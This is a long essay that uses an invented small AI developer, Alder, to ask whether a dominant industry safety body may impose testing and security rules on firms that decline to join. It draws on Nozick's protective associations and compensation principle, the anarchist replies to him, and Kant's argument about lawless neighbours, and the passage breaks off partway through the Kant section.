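# Whether dominant actors may impose safety requirements on non-participants who pose no direct threat

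## The question and its terms

Safety rules often come from bodies that not everyone has joined. A trade association writes a standard for its members, a supplier attaches conditions to what it sells, or a group of states signs a treaty, and in time the rule affects people who never agreed to it. A dominant actor, as the term is used here, is a body strong enough that those who refuse its rules cannot in practice avoid their effects. It may be an association, a supplier, a group of firms, a state or a bloc of states. A non-participant is a person, firm or state that has not agreed to the dominant actor's rules. Political philosophers have long asked what dominant actors may do to non-participants. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined "independents" who refuse to join a private protection agency. The proposals of 2026 to slow the most advanced AI work raise the same question about companies that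 stay out.

This report uses an invented example throughout. Alder is a small AI developer with forty employees. It owns no data centre and rents its compute (the chips and data-centre capacity it uses to train and run its models) from a large cloud company. Nothing Alder has made has harmed anyone. The large developers and their suppliers have formed a safety body, whose members open their work to inspection, secure their models to a common standard and test each new model for a fixed period before release. The body invites Alder to join, but Alder declines because it finds the fees too high and the testing period better suited to companies with bigger staffs.

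Alder has broken no promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which this matters. Players may commit beforehand to safe conduct, but the commitment stands only if all parties agree. A player who commits and then acts unsafely risks being slowed down as a penalty, either by a partner who kept the commitment, who also slows down, or by an outside institution. If a player refused to commit, the paper labels the same unsafe conduct "honest", and the model does not penalize it. Because the model penalizes unsafe conduct only when it breaks a commitment, members who want to bind Alder need some other ground, and the obvious candidate is risk.

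### Direct and passive risk

Direct risk is the chance that a party harms others by its own acts, without further wrongdoing by anyone else. If Alder sold a medical assistant that gave patients the wrong doses, or ran a program that damaged strangers' computers through a fault nobody had exploited, the risk would be direct, and few people would doubt that somebody may make Alder stop. A clean record does not prove the absence of direct risk, since Alder may have been lucky. In this example, Alder's direct risk is negligible by stipulation. Real cases are rarely this clear, and an alleged passive risk sometimes turns out to be a direct one that nobody has examined closely.

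In this report, passive risk means risk that a party adds without threatening anyone by its own acts. The phrase has no settled meaning in this debate. This working definition covers three forms.

One form is conduct that others cannot check. Alder says that its newest model will not help a user design a pathogen, but nobody outside the company has tested it. This form is unusual because there may be no danger behind it. If Alder's account is true, the public is safe and the members lack only evidence of it. An honest inspection would either clear Alder or find a direct risk.

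Another is the possession of assets that others can steal or misuse. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of Alder's model, the file of numbers that training produces, from a badly guarded server and runs the model without its safeguards. The harm requires a second wrongdoer, but Alder's carelessness made the theft possible, and people ordinarily blame someone who leaves a dangerous thing unlocked. Misuse by paying customers also belongs in this category. Members of the safety body carry the same risk, perhaps a larger one if their models are more capable, so the complaint against Alder has to be that it guards its model worse than they guard theirs.

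The remaining form is competitive pressure on rivals. For example, a larger company cuts its testing from eight weeks to three because Alder is about to release a similar product. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a race with very large rewards for arriving first, in which a firm that moves compute and money from building capabilities to safety risks losing ground if its rivals don't do the same. That argument concerns frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. A firm far behind them exerts much less pressure.

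Competitive pressure is also the hardest form to blame on the outsider. The larger company chose to cut its testing, and most people think that a business may compete even when competition tempts its rivals to behave badly. Yet it is the form that members can do least about by mild means. Inspectors can check what Alder does and better security can protect its weights, but only a slowdown by Alder would relieve the pressure on a rival.

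Members of the safety body probably have another grievance. They pay for inspections and delay their products, which makes the public trust AI a little more, and that trust helps Alder sell its own products even though Alder did not contribute. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden. The complaint is about fairness, and it can apply to an outsider who endangers nobody. Suppose Alder tests its models as long as any member does and guards them better, but contributes nothing to the inspectors who sustain public trust. It is free-riding without adding any risk of theft. Now suppose Alder joins and pays its dues in full, but leaves its weights on an open server. It no longer free-rides, but it adds a good deal of risk. A fee might answer the complaint in the first case, while only a security standard would help in the second.

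The two complaints are hard to separate because carelessness can cause both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that firms will take too little care because one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry while its competitors bear most of the cost. The careless firm saves money at its rivals' expense, but its conduct is dangerous because it could cause an accident, regardless of who profits. The paper also argues that a mandate could raise frontier firms' profits as well as general welfare, because it would spare those firms a collapse of public trust. So members who say they want to bind Alder for the sake of safety may be sincere, and even right, and still stand to gain.

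The case of the man who refused vaccination raises the question of whether fairness alone can ever justify compulsion. Nozick thought it could not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, people in his minimal state who hope to free-ride on its suppression of crime are free to try.

### Force, law and withholding

Suppose the members decide that Alder must follow their testing rule whether or not it joins. They could use force, sending their guards into the building to disconnect the machines. They could go to a legislature, which might make the rule a condition of selling AI models, backed by fines and ultimately by police. Or the cloud company, itself a member, could refuse to rent Alder any more compute until Alder complies. This last method is withholding, which means refusing to supply or deal with someone who does not comply.

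Coercion here means getting someone to comply by force or by threatening to make them worse off than they are entitled to be. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives a similar definition, drawn from Nozick and Alan Wertheimer, on which a threat is coercive when the person making it has no independent right to impose the restriction. Private guards who disconnect Alder's machines plainly coerce it. Law also counts as coercion on the definition used here because it is backed by force, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion treats the state's enforcement of law as one of the clearest uses of the idea. Calling law coercive does not settle whether it is just. A police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot coerces him, but may be entirely in the right.

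Withholding is harder to classify, because nobody physically interferes with Alder or its property. The classification depends on what one compares the refusal with. Kiener's *Coercion* describes an example Nozick used to show this. A slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal looks like an offer when compared with what usually happens, because it improves the slave's position, but it is a threat when compared with what morality requires, which is no beating and no slavery.

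Alder's position is the reverse. The cloud company has renewed the contract every year, so a refusal leaves Alder worse off than it would normally be. It doesn't leave Alder worse off than it is entitled to be unless Alder has a claim to renewal, which customers usually don't have. The answer would change if the company cut Alder off halfway through a term that Alder had paid for, unless the contract allowed it.

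Whether a refusal is coercive also depends on the alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss an AI assistant that refuses on principle to buy meat for its user. They see no coercion so long as the user can easily turn to another assistant or go to the shop, but the refusal may well be coercive once that assistant has become the standard way to shop. They write about users, but the reasoning also applies to developers who need compute. Alder can move its business if one of ten cloud companies turns it away, but if all ten have agreed to do so, it has no alternative and their refusal may well be coercive.

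Zimmerman, as Kiener reports, goes further and holds that even an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better. For example, an employer might offer a badly paid job and block the worker from finding work elsewhere. An agreement among suppliers to refuse to deal with Alder unless Alder becomes a member looks a lot like that. So a refusal to deal can be an ordinary use of one's freedom or a form of coercion, and one cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

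Some schemes only reward firms that join. The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, certify frontier developers that opt in. Certified firms would be protected from tort liability (civil claims for damages) when customers misuse their models. A firm that stayed out would keep its current legal position, so the proposal is an offer by either of Nozick's comparisons, provided that existing liability law treats the firm fairly. It would look less like an offer if cloud companies began to turn away every firm without a certificate.

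### Justification and legitimacy

Suppose Alder's weights are easy to steal, and the safety body's security rule would fix the problem at modest cost. Even if Alder's own engineers agree with the whole rule, Alder can still ask what gives a group of its competitors the right to command it. Justification, in the sense used here, is a good moral reason for a rule or an act of enforcement, whoever carries it out. Legitimacy is the right of a particular body to make and enforce the rule. The security rule is justified, but its merits don't give the safety body the right to impose it on Alder.

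The distinction owes most to Simmons (1999), an article about states. *Justification and Legitimacy* defines a state's legitimacy as a complex right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to coerce them if they do not. On the view Simmons takes from John Locke, this right must come from actual dealings between the state and each person, above all that person's consent. The state's good qualities do not create the right, just as a business can be efficient, generous and useful to its customers without gaining a right to have you as a client. Merely staying away from the business is also not an attack on its customers. And someone who gives others benefits they did not ask for gains no right to direct them, which counts against any attempt to derive a duty to obey from Alder's free ride.

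All this fits the safety body rather well, since the body resembles a business more than a state does. But Simmons writes that people may decline to join even arrangements essential to the well-being of others, provided that their participation is not necessary for success. That condition matters a great deal for AI, because the permission does not cover refusing to join a safety scheme that a single outsider could wreck. Elsewhere in the article he holds that if refusals alone would make an institution unviable, this counts against its right to coerce the unwilling. The two remarks are compatible if Alder can have a duty to cooperate that the safety body has no right to enforce, which is a coherent position but an uncomfortable one if the danger is grave.

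The answer also depends on how demanding the standard of legitimacy is. Simmons concludes that no existing state is legitimate, because none has the free consent of everyone it governs. By that standard a national parliament fails as the club of competitors does, even if by less. Other philosophers require less. John Rawls, whom Simmons criticises on this point, asked whether reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse the constitution under which power is exercised. We can distinguish a good rule from a right to impose it without requiring unanimous consent, and dropping that requirement makes it easier to state how a parliament differs from a trade body. Anderson (2011), who treats coercion as a form of enforcement and not merely as pressure on someone's choices, argues that a state's authority depends on its monopoly on the right to coerce. If so, suppliers who jointly coerce Alder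 are exercising a power that belongs to the state, however good their rule.

A body without legitimacy may still act rightly. Simmons uses "justification" mainly for kinds of state, but at the end of the article he adds that anyone may perform some particular acts, and that even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists. If the cloud company notices thieves copying Alder's weights, it may cut the connection without having any right to govern Alder. If it sets a standing rule about how Alder must test its models every year, however, it claims a continuing power to direct the firm. A parliament with every right to regulate AI could still pass an unjustified rule, such as a testing requirement so expensive that only the largest companies survived it, with no gain in safety.

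### Four questions for every case

1. What risk does the outsider add? It may be direct, or passive in one or more of the three forms, and what counts is how far it exceeds the risk that members add themselves. If the only complaint is that the outsider has not paid its share, the answer is none.

2. Who imposes the rule, and how? A parliament, a supplier and a group of competitors can impose identical words with very different standing, and a supplier's refusal weighs more when there is no other supplier.

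3. What is the outsider owed? Alder might claim reasons for the decision, a hearing before someone other than its rivals, time to adapt, or money for what it loses. A firm that has harmed nobody has a stronger claim to these than one that has.

4. Can the outsider comply without joining? Alder could admit an independent inspector, meet the security standard and test its models for the full period, while paying no dues and staying out of whatever else the members agree among themselves. If the safety body would accept that, it is asking Alder for safety. If it insists on membership as well, it needs a further reason, and the risk that Alder adds will not supply one.

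## Nozick's protective association and the people who refuse to join

A safety body that wants to bind Alder needs authority that the company never gave it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) tried to show that a private company could come to rule outsiders without violating anyone's rights. In the first part of the book, he describes an imaginary history in which people with no government buy protection from competing companies and unintentionally create a small state.

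Nozick wrote *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* to answer anarchists, and he accepted many of their beliefs. On his view, people have natural rights that do not come from any government, and nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent more violations by others. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, places the book in a dispute among American libertarians. In 1969 the twenty-year-old Roy Childs wrote an open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand, who favoured a minimal state. Childs asked her to imagine a citizen who sets up a service that competes with the state's. If the state shuts the service down, it has used force against someone who attacked nobody. If it leaves the service alone, it is one competitor among several and no longer a state. Rand responded by cancelling his subscription to her newsletter. According to the Stanford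 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an encounter with another anarchist, the economist Murray Rothbard, prompted Nozick to work on a proper reply.

### From protection company to minimal state

Nozick begins with people who have no government. They may defend themselves, take back what others have stolen and punish wrongdoers, but they do it badly. Feuds drag on, and weak people cannot punish strong ones. So neighbours form groups whose members answer one another's calls for help. Nobody likes being on call at all hours, so some people start selling protection as a business. These groups and companies are the protective associations. When two members quarrel, their association uses some procedure to find out who is right.

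One association then becomes dominant. Nozick thinks this market differs from others because the value of protection depends on how strong other people's protectors are. The second-best shoes in town are still good shoes, but customers of the second-strongest association lose every dispute with customers of the strongest, so they leave. Two associations may also divide the territory, or fight to a draw and agree on a common court. In all these cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system of judgment.

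A few people still refuse to join. Suppose Ruth, an independent, believes that Tom, a member, has stolen her horse. She questions some neighbours, decides he is guilty and sets out to take back the horse and punish him. Ruth may be right, and she has as much natural right to punish a thief as anyone else. Nozick argues that the association may nevertheless stop her until it has investigated. Tom may refuse to be punished by anyone who has not first established his guilt, and he may hire the association to enforce that refusal. Philosophers call these claims procedural rights because they concern how others must establish the facts before acting. The association announces that it will punish anyone who uses against its members a procedure that it considers unreliable or unfair, or that it knows too little about.

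At this point the association controls the use of force but protects only its customers. Nozick calls this an ultraminimal state. It has also left Ruth worse off, because she can no longer enforce her rights against Tom or any other member. To compensate her, the association must protect her against its members, sometimes for less than the normal price. Once it does so, almost everyone in the territory has protection, and a minimal state exists. As Warren notes, the association still has no say in disputes between independents who want to settle them among themselves.

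Outsiders cannot check what Alder or Ruth does, but the two cases differ in what each does to other people. Ruth is about to do something to Tom that would be a serious wrong if he were innocent, so she has to establish his guilt first. Nozick relies on the principle that if someone knows an act would violate another person's rights unless a certain condition holds, they may not do it without finding out whether the condition holds. Alder, by contrast, trains a model on compute it has paid for, and does nothing to the safety body's members that would need an excuse. Procedural rights therefore do not entitle the members to inspect Alder, so they have to argue that its work is risky.

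### Which steps rest on strength

The association's authority over its members is rightful because they consented to join. It becomes dominant through its strength and customers' wish to be on the winning side. Becoming dominant need not violate anyone's rights, but it gives the association no new ones. The association may ban Ruth's private justice because Tom had a right to resist her procedure and transferred that right to it.

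Ruth could object that the association's procedures are the unreliable ones. In principle, she has the same right as the association to resist a procedure she has reason to distrust. Its opinion prevails over hers because the association would win a fight. Nozick acknowledges this in a passage that Warren quotes, writing that the association claims no monopoly but occupies "a unique position by virtue of its power". The last step, compensation, rests on right instead of power, since the association has a duty to compensate Ruth.

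Early in the book, Nozick writes that any legitimacy a state has in coercing people without their consent comes from moral prohibitions that individuals may already enforce. So if the members of a dominant association may not stop Ruth, the association may not stop her either, however large it grows. Kant thought that private judges with equal standing needed a common public authority, but Nozick lets the stronger judge prevail, provided that it acts within everyone's rights and pays any compensation it owes.

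For Alder, the size of the safety body explains why its rule would probably prevail, but does not help justify it. Ten companies have no more right to impose a wrong rule than one company does.

### Neither banning every risk nor selling permission for it

Nozick considers a policy that would let people do anything to one another as long as they paid full compensation afterwards, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. He asks the reader to imagine a man who hears that a neighbour broke an arm and collected $2,000, and who thinks the neighbour got a good deal. If the man were then told that his own arm might be broken next month for the same payment, he would probably spend the month afraid. So would other people who heard that such attacks were allowed. Most of them would never be attacked, and nobody would compensate them for their fear, because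 no particular attacker caused it. The argument doesn't apply to every loss, since few people would be afraid that somebody might borrow their car and pay in full for the inconvenience.

Paying afterwards also divides the gains unfairly. Suppose a film company would pay up to $900 to use your garden for a day, and you would accept anything above $200. If the company has to ask first, you will settle on a price between those figures. If it may use the garden and compensate you later, you get $200 and it keeps the whole $700 gain. Payment is also uncertain, because nobody can compensate a dead person and someone who takes a risk may not know whether he could afford to pay for the damage.

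The opposite policy would ban every act that might cross another person's boundaries without consent. People would fear punishment for accidents. Sometimes consent cannot be obtained in advance because the victim is not yet known or cannot communicate. A ban would also stop valuable activities. Mines and railways may endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, but people allow trains and forbid the game because trains are worth the danger.

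Nozick also worries about risks that may each be too small to frighten anyone, though a thousand of them together would frighten everybody. Banning all of them would be excessive, but someone has to decide which to allow, and in a world without government nobody has the right to decide. He admits he has no mechanism for making that decision. This gap matters here because Alder may well be one of several hundred small developers, none of them alarming alone.

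### The epileptic driver

Nozick's position is clearest in his example of a driver who has epilepsy. The driver might have a seizure at the wheel and kill someone, or he might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and nobody can tell in advance which. Nozick holds that others may forbid him to drive, but that the people made safer by the ban must compensate him, because having to rely on taxis or a chauffeur is a serious burden in a society built around cars.

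Nozick generalises the example into the principle of compensation, which says that when people are disadvantaged by a ban on acts that might cause harm but might not, those who gain security from the ban must compensate them. He does not want this to cover everyone who dislikes a ban. You may stop a man from playing Russian roulette on you without compensating him. Neighbours who stop a factory owner from using an efficient but very dangerous process owe him nothing for the profits he loses.

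Nozick first tries to separate these cases by asking whether nearly everybody does the activity, as with driving. The difficulty is that roulette can be described as having fun and the dangerous process as earning a living, which are both things nearly everybody does. So he asks instead whether a prohibition disadvantages a person compared with the normal situation. A manufacturer who loses his most profitable option but has other good ones is in much the same position as everyone else, whereas someone who loses his only way of earning a living is not.

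Nozick argues that others may have a right to stop the driver only if they pay him. This is his reply to the objection that they either have a right to stop him and owe him nothing, or have no such right and should leave him alone. Similarly, a city may have the right to take land for a railway only if it pays the owner.

The driver also cannot hold out for a high price. Nozick lets two people split the gain when they trade something both want. But when one party sells only an end to the danger he poses, he should be compensated only for what he loses by ending it. Under this rule, Alder may ask the members to cover its disadvantage, but it may not charge them whatever they would pay to stop worrying.

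### When the danger needs somebody else's wrong

The danger from Alder's badly guarded weights depends on a thief deciding to steal them, whereas no one decides to have a seizure. Nozick discusses a related difference when he writes about pre-emptive attack.

Nozick starts from the common view that a country may strike first at a neighbour that is about to attack, but not at one that is growing stronger and might attack some day. He explains the difference by pointing out that the growing neighbour has to make a further decision to do wrong before there is any danger. The lower chance of attack isn't enough to explain it. To show this, he imagines a neighbour that is about to switch on a new device which has only a modest chance of conquering the other country. The country may defend itself against the device, even if that chance is no higher than the chance that a growing neighbour will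 one day invade.

Nozick concludes from this that others may forbid wrong decisions, the acts that carry them out, and acts that are dangerous even without a further wrong decision, but may not forbid an innocent act merely because it makes the same person more likely to choose to do wrong later. Nobody therefore has a right to stop people from joining a rival protective association, even though it might become an oppressor once it has enough members.

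Alder's weights raise a further problem, because someone other than Alder would commit the later wrong. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which a person publishes the plans of bank alarm systems. Publication does no harm unless someone decides to rob a bank. He thinks the best candidates for a ban are acts whose only possible purpose is to help wrongdoers, but he leaves the matter open.

This reasoning protects Alder most when the complaint is that it puts competitive pressure on its rivals. A rival that cuts its testing makes the bad decision itself, and Alder has done nothing that would be wrong if its rivals behaved well. Alder gets less protection when nobody can check its conduct. An untested model might do damage by accident, without any further wrongdoing, and in that case Alder is like the driver. If the members fear only that Alder's managers will some day decide to misuse the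 model, Alder is like the growing neighbour, and the members have to wait.

Theft is a harder case. Alder has a legitimate reason to hold its weights, unlike someone whose only purpose is to help burglars. But it has no such reason to keep them on an open server, and a security rule would leave its business intact. If carelessness with something so dangerous already wrongs the people it exposes, others may forbid it, whatever a thief later decides. Nozick's limit doesn't settle whether such carelessness is a wrong, because he states the limit in terms of wrong decisions and assumes we already know which decisions are wrong. I think gross carelessness is a wrong, which would allow a rule requiring Alder to secure its weights, but still not a rule requiring it to slow down to keep its rivals from cutting corners on safety.

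### What the members would owe Alder

The compensation rule is easier to test with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone steals Alder's weights and causes $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year. The members' security rules would cost Alder $4 million a year and reduce the chance of theft to 1 in 10,000, which lowers the expected harm to $1 million a year. The rules therefore prevent $9 million of expected harm a year for $4 million.

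On Nozick's principle, those who gain the security should be willing to pay for it. Here they could give Alder the full $4 million and still come out $5 million ahead. If the rules reduced the chance of theft only to 8 in 10,000, they would prevent $2 million of harm, and paying $4 million for them would not make sense. They break even if they reduce the chance to 6 in 10,000. Nozick regards it as a merit of the principle that bans that cost more than they are worth will not happen. But nobody can measure the chance of such a theft that finely. If it had been 1 in 10,000 from the start, the expected harm without the rules would have been only $1 million a year, and the rules would have been a waste.

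So far this assumes that Alder can claim its entire cost. Suppose instead that the safety body has ten members and each already spends $4 million a year on the same precautions. Alder is then no worse off than a normal company in its field, so Nozick's principle entitles it to no compensation. That seems right as far as it goes, since it would be odd for members to pay Alder for doing what they do at their own expense.

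But the same cost can burden a small company more than a large one. If Alder's revenue is $12 million, the $4 million cost of following the rules is a third of it, while a member with revenue of $20 billion would hardly notice that amount. Suppose that companies of Alder's size normally spend 5 per cent of their revenue on security, which for Alder would be $600,000. Alder could say that its special disadvantage is the other $3.4 million. The members could answer that training AI models is nothing like driving, because few people do it, and that Alder's forty employees could find other work. Nozick's text probably supports the members, because he gives the owner of the dangerous factory no compensation. Alder's claim is stronger against any part of the rules that costs small firms a lot without making anybody safer, such as a testing period designed around large staffs.

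Paying Alder in full would also tempt the members to leave. Each of the ten would spend $4 million on its own security and another $400,000 on Alder's, while a company outside the body would have its costs covered. Warren raises the same problem for the protective association, whose customers might quit to get the cheaper rate offered to holdouts. Nozick answered that independents get protection only against the association's members, so full membership remains worth buying. That answer doesn't apply well to the safety body, because its members pay mainly for precautions, and Alder would get the same precautions for free.

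Another question is who should pay to compensate Alder. Most of the $9 million benefit goes to the public. If 300 million people shared the $4 million, each would owe a little over one cent a year. A government can collect that money and a private safety body can't, which is a practical reason to prefer law if anyone is to compensate Alder.

### Apocalypse insurance

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that payment should go the other way, from whoever creates a risk to the people exposed to it, and that it should be made in advance. He called this "apocalypse insurance" and had in mind AI developers that might cause human extinction. Nobody could collect damages after extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit would not deter developers.

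The scheme would charge Alder $10 million a year for the risk as it stands. If Alder spent $4 million on security, the charge would fall to $1 million and Alder's total cost to $5 million, so Alder would tighten its security without an order.

| Arrangement | Alder spends on security | Alder pays those exposed | Others pay Alder | Net yearly cost to Alder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
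| Rule with full compensation | $4m | $0 | $4m | $0 |
| Rule, no special disadvantage | $4m | $0 | $0 | $4m |
| Advance payment, better security | $4m | $1m | $0 | $5m |
| Advance payment, no change | $0 | $10m | $0 | $10m |

In the epileptic driver's case, the driver starts with the freedom to drive and others must compensate them for losing it, whereas in Soares's, the public starts with a right to be free of the risk and the developer must buy permission to impose it. Yet Nozick also considered something very like the second arrangement. One of his three options for risky acts is to allow them if the agent compensates everyone who bears the risk, whether or not any harm follows. He called payment for each risk fairer than a system in which people accept normal risks from one another, and doubted it mainly because the payments would be cumbersome. He also suggested that it might be the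 next best thing for risks of death, since nobody can compensate the dead.

Requiring advance payment for the risk of extinction would come close to a ban. At $1 million a life, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing eight billion people would cost $8 trillion a year. The scheme also needs a rule for who creates the risk. A developer whose model might escape its control clearly creates the risk. If the risk comes from theft, Alder could fairly ask why it should pay the whole premium when the thief would do the harm, though the thief is unlikely to buy insurance.

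### The anarchist objections

The *Journal of Libertarian Studies* began in 1977 with a series of attacks on Nozick. The best known is Rothbard's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, available from Mises Daily. Rothbard objected mainly that Nozick's argument lets people use force against someone who has wronged nobody. Once fear of a "risky" activity is enough, he wrote, "the sky is the limit", and any tyranny can be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* raise a related doubt about whether there is any right against fear.

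Nozick limits this by requiring people who forbid something out of fear to compensate those they disadvantage, which makes fearful prohibitions expensive. But the limit fails when the members bear the same burden as the outsider and therefore owe nothing. A group of rich companies could adopt a burdensome rule, follow it themselves and impose it on Alder without paying any compensation. Rothbard's complaint is strongest against that kind of rule.

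Nozick's association may stop procedures that it knows to be unreliable, and also those it knows too little about. Warren would let it stop only aggressive acts. An armed robber who tries to enter your house has begun one, but known robbers who meet for pizza have not, even if the meeting makes a robbery more likely. On this test, Alder is free to leave its server open. But Warren concedes in a footnote that the test does not obviously handle drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. These are the closest everyday analogies to careless AI development, and most people would want somebody to be able to stop such activities before anyone is hurt.

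Anyone who allows such bans must say how large a risk justifies one. Nozick points out that his own tradition cannot easily use the natural method, which is to multiply the chance of harm by its size and set a limit. His tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Because it counts every certain harm, however small, it has no principled way to say which small chances of harm count. He hoped that a better theory would draw the line on other grounds, but admitted that no one had produced one. He therefore gives no way to decide whether Alder's $10 million of expected harm is enough to justify a ban. A legislature could pick a figure and defend it as reasonable, but a private association that picks one is again relying on its strength.

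Randy Barnett objected that compensation cannot replace consent. An exchange is permissible if I accept your price, but paying me after you take something only repairs a wrong. Warren thinks this partly misreads Nozick, who does not hold that compensation makes every violation permissible. Nozick claims that, in certain cases of risk, a compensated ban violates no right. According to Warren, the philosopher Eric Mack replied that Barnett assumes what he needs to prove, since the dispute is over whether there was a violation. Mack's reply seems fair, but it leaves open who decides how much compensation is enough. Nozick lets a refused offer count as compensation, so if Alder refuses $4 million as too little, someone other than Alder must decide whether the sum was fair.

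Childs mocked the association for offering its own services, or, as he put it, "nothing less than the State", as compensation for lost independence. Warren corrects him slightly, since Nozick seems to let people turn the offer down. Childs's criticism still applies to a safety body that would compensate Alder with free membership, because Alder has already declined membership and would value it much less than cash.

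### Whether the story has to be likely

Even a perfectly just imaginary history may seem to have little to do with real institutions. Warren distinguishes two readings of Nozick's purpose. On the weak reading, he wants to show only that a minimal state could arise without universal consent and without violating rights. On the strong reading, he wants to show that one would have arisen if nobody's rights had been violated, and that this justifies a minimal state today. By the same reasoning, if someone steals your car, you should get it back because you would still have it if the thief had respected your rights.

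Warren divides Nozick's account into three stages, in which protective associations form, one becomes dominant, and the dominant one restricts and compensates outsiders. He accepts that the first two could happen but doubts that they would, because people might buy separate services from specialised firms, and several companies might coexist indefinitely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rothbard argued that if protection naturally tended towards monopoly, at least one state in history should have grown from willing subscribers, but none has. Childs objected to calling a federation of associations a monopoly, since by that standard the world's farmers have a monopoly on food.

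The weak reading is enough for the present question, which is whether a dominant safety body could act justly towards Alder if one appeared, not whether one was bound to appear. So the third stage matters most, and Warren thinks it fails on both readings. His verdict depends on a strict view of rights, on which a person's boundaries may be crossed only when consent is impossible, when moral catastrophe is imminent, or when crossing one boundary prevents the crossing of another. He is doubtful about some of these exceptions. Someone with a less strict view can accept Nozick's third stage, but then has to explain why the exceptions stop at a minimal state. Warren suspects that they do not, and points out that by 1989 Nozick himself had called his earlier libertarianism "seriously inadequate".

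Nozick left open whether rights give way to prevent what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and this exception could matter a great deal for AI. The harm from a theft from Alder that might cost $10 billion over some future decade is hardly imminent, but the harm from a model that could help somebody start a pandemic next month might be. In that second case, a safety body could act against Alder even on a fairly strict view of rights, although only while the emergency lasted.

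Mack has defended Nozick against Rothbard at greater length, in an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, though he does not accept all of Nozick's argument. Warren reports that Mack thinks Nozick shifts between treating a right as a boundary that nobody may cross without permission and treating it as only a claim to payment from anyone who crosses it. Mack suggests that one could read Nozick as starting from the second idea and arguing that, in most situations, people need the first. He also argues that Nozick's principles permit a state that may tax people, which is slightly more than a minimal state, but nothing beyond that.

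If rights begin as claims to payment, stopping a risky act in advance instead of charging for the damage needs a justification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that view permits suppression where due compensation would be impossible or severely difficult. Alder fits this condition because its $50 million in assets would cover only half of one per cent of a $10 billion loss. Its clean record doesn't answer the objection, which is that Alder could not pay if it did cause such a loss. But it could answer the objection by buying insurance or by guarding its weights well enough to make a large loss very unlikely, and neither would require it to join the safety body.

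## Kant's neighbour who lives under no shared law

Nozick's association may stop Ruth because she is about to punish Tom by an unreliable procedure. Immanuel Kant went further in a footnote to *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on how states might end war. He argued that people could have a right to compel a neighbour who had attacked nobody and had no plan to.

Kant holds that you may compel a neighbour who shares no law with you either to enter a state of civil law with you or to leave your neighbourhood, even if he has never touched you or your property. In Kant's view, the neighbour's lawless condition constantly threatens you, and he injures you simply by living near you. Among people who live under the same civil law, Kant accepts the usual view that nobody may treat another person as an enemy unless that person has actively injured them, because an authority with power over both gives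 each security against the other. His general principle is that all people who can affect one another must live under some civil constitution.

A farmer might be able to move to the next valley. Relocating would not distance Alder from other people, because it sells over the internet and thieves could copy its weights to any country. To move away, Alder would have to give up the models that worry them, so Kant's choice would be harsher for the company than for the farmer.

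### How far Alder resembles the neighbour

The neighbour's case is closest to the form of passive risk in which others cannot check a party's conduct. He offers no guarantee of how he will behave, just as Alder offers no guarantee of how its untested model will behave.

Alder could remove this doubt by admitting an independent inspector, but the neighbour could not answer Kant's complaint by proving that he was kind, because he would still be the only judge of what he owed others and when he might use force. Alder would be in the neighbour's position if it passed every inspection and then announced that no court had authority over it.

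Alder pays taxes, signs contracts and answers lawsuits in the same courts as the members of the safety body. Kant's footnote therefore seems to protect it, since he says that among people who share a civil law, only active injury justifies hostile treatment. The members might reply that no statute yet covers the testing of AI models, so on this subject they and Alder still live without a shared law. But their legal system also lets people do what no statute forbids, so Alder may release its model without a test if no law requires one. This gap in the law may be dangerous, and the members can ask the legislature to close it.

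Real states do not always fit Kant's division between lawlessness and civil society. Varden (2025), in *Kant on Political Obligations*, asks why women would have to obey a state that neither protected them against rape in marriage nor let them own property. She thinks Kantians must rethink the division when they judge actual states. People whom the law leaves exposed to a dangerous technology could perhaps use part of this argument, though their situation is far less severe. It would give them a complaint against the state, but it would not transfer the state's powers to ten companies.

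Kant gives even less help to members who complain of competitive pressure. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that a bad example set by one free person does not infringe another's rights. A large company that cuts its testing because Alder tests briefly has followed a bad example. Kant worried that standing armies provoke states into an unlimited arms race, but he proposed that all states gradually abolish them.

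### Why good neighbours still need a judge

The footnote doesn't make clear how somebody can injure you without doing anything. Kant gave a fuller argument two years later in the *Doctrine of Right*, his main work on law, which the philosopher Arthur Ripstein reconstructs in *Force and Freedom* (2009). Ripstein explains in the chapter *Three Defects in the State of Nature* that Thomas Hobbes and John Locke had blamed the problems of life without government on human failings such as bias and limited knowledge, but Kant's argument is meant to hold "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be".

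Suppose Hannah and Otto settle on opposite sides of a stream in a country with no government. Hannah fences an unowned meadow and tells Otto to keep his cows off it. Otto may not push her off the spot where she is standing, because that would be an attack on her body. But Hannah wants him to stay out of the whole meadow even when she is away, and he had no such duty before she fenced it. Her freedom to build a fence doesn't explain how she can give Otto a new duty by her own decision. Ripstein calls this the problem of unilateral choice. Kant's solution is a rule, made in everyone's name, including Otto's, that authorises everyone to acquire property on the same terms. Kantians call the source of such a rule an omnilateral will, meaning the will of all the parties together.

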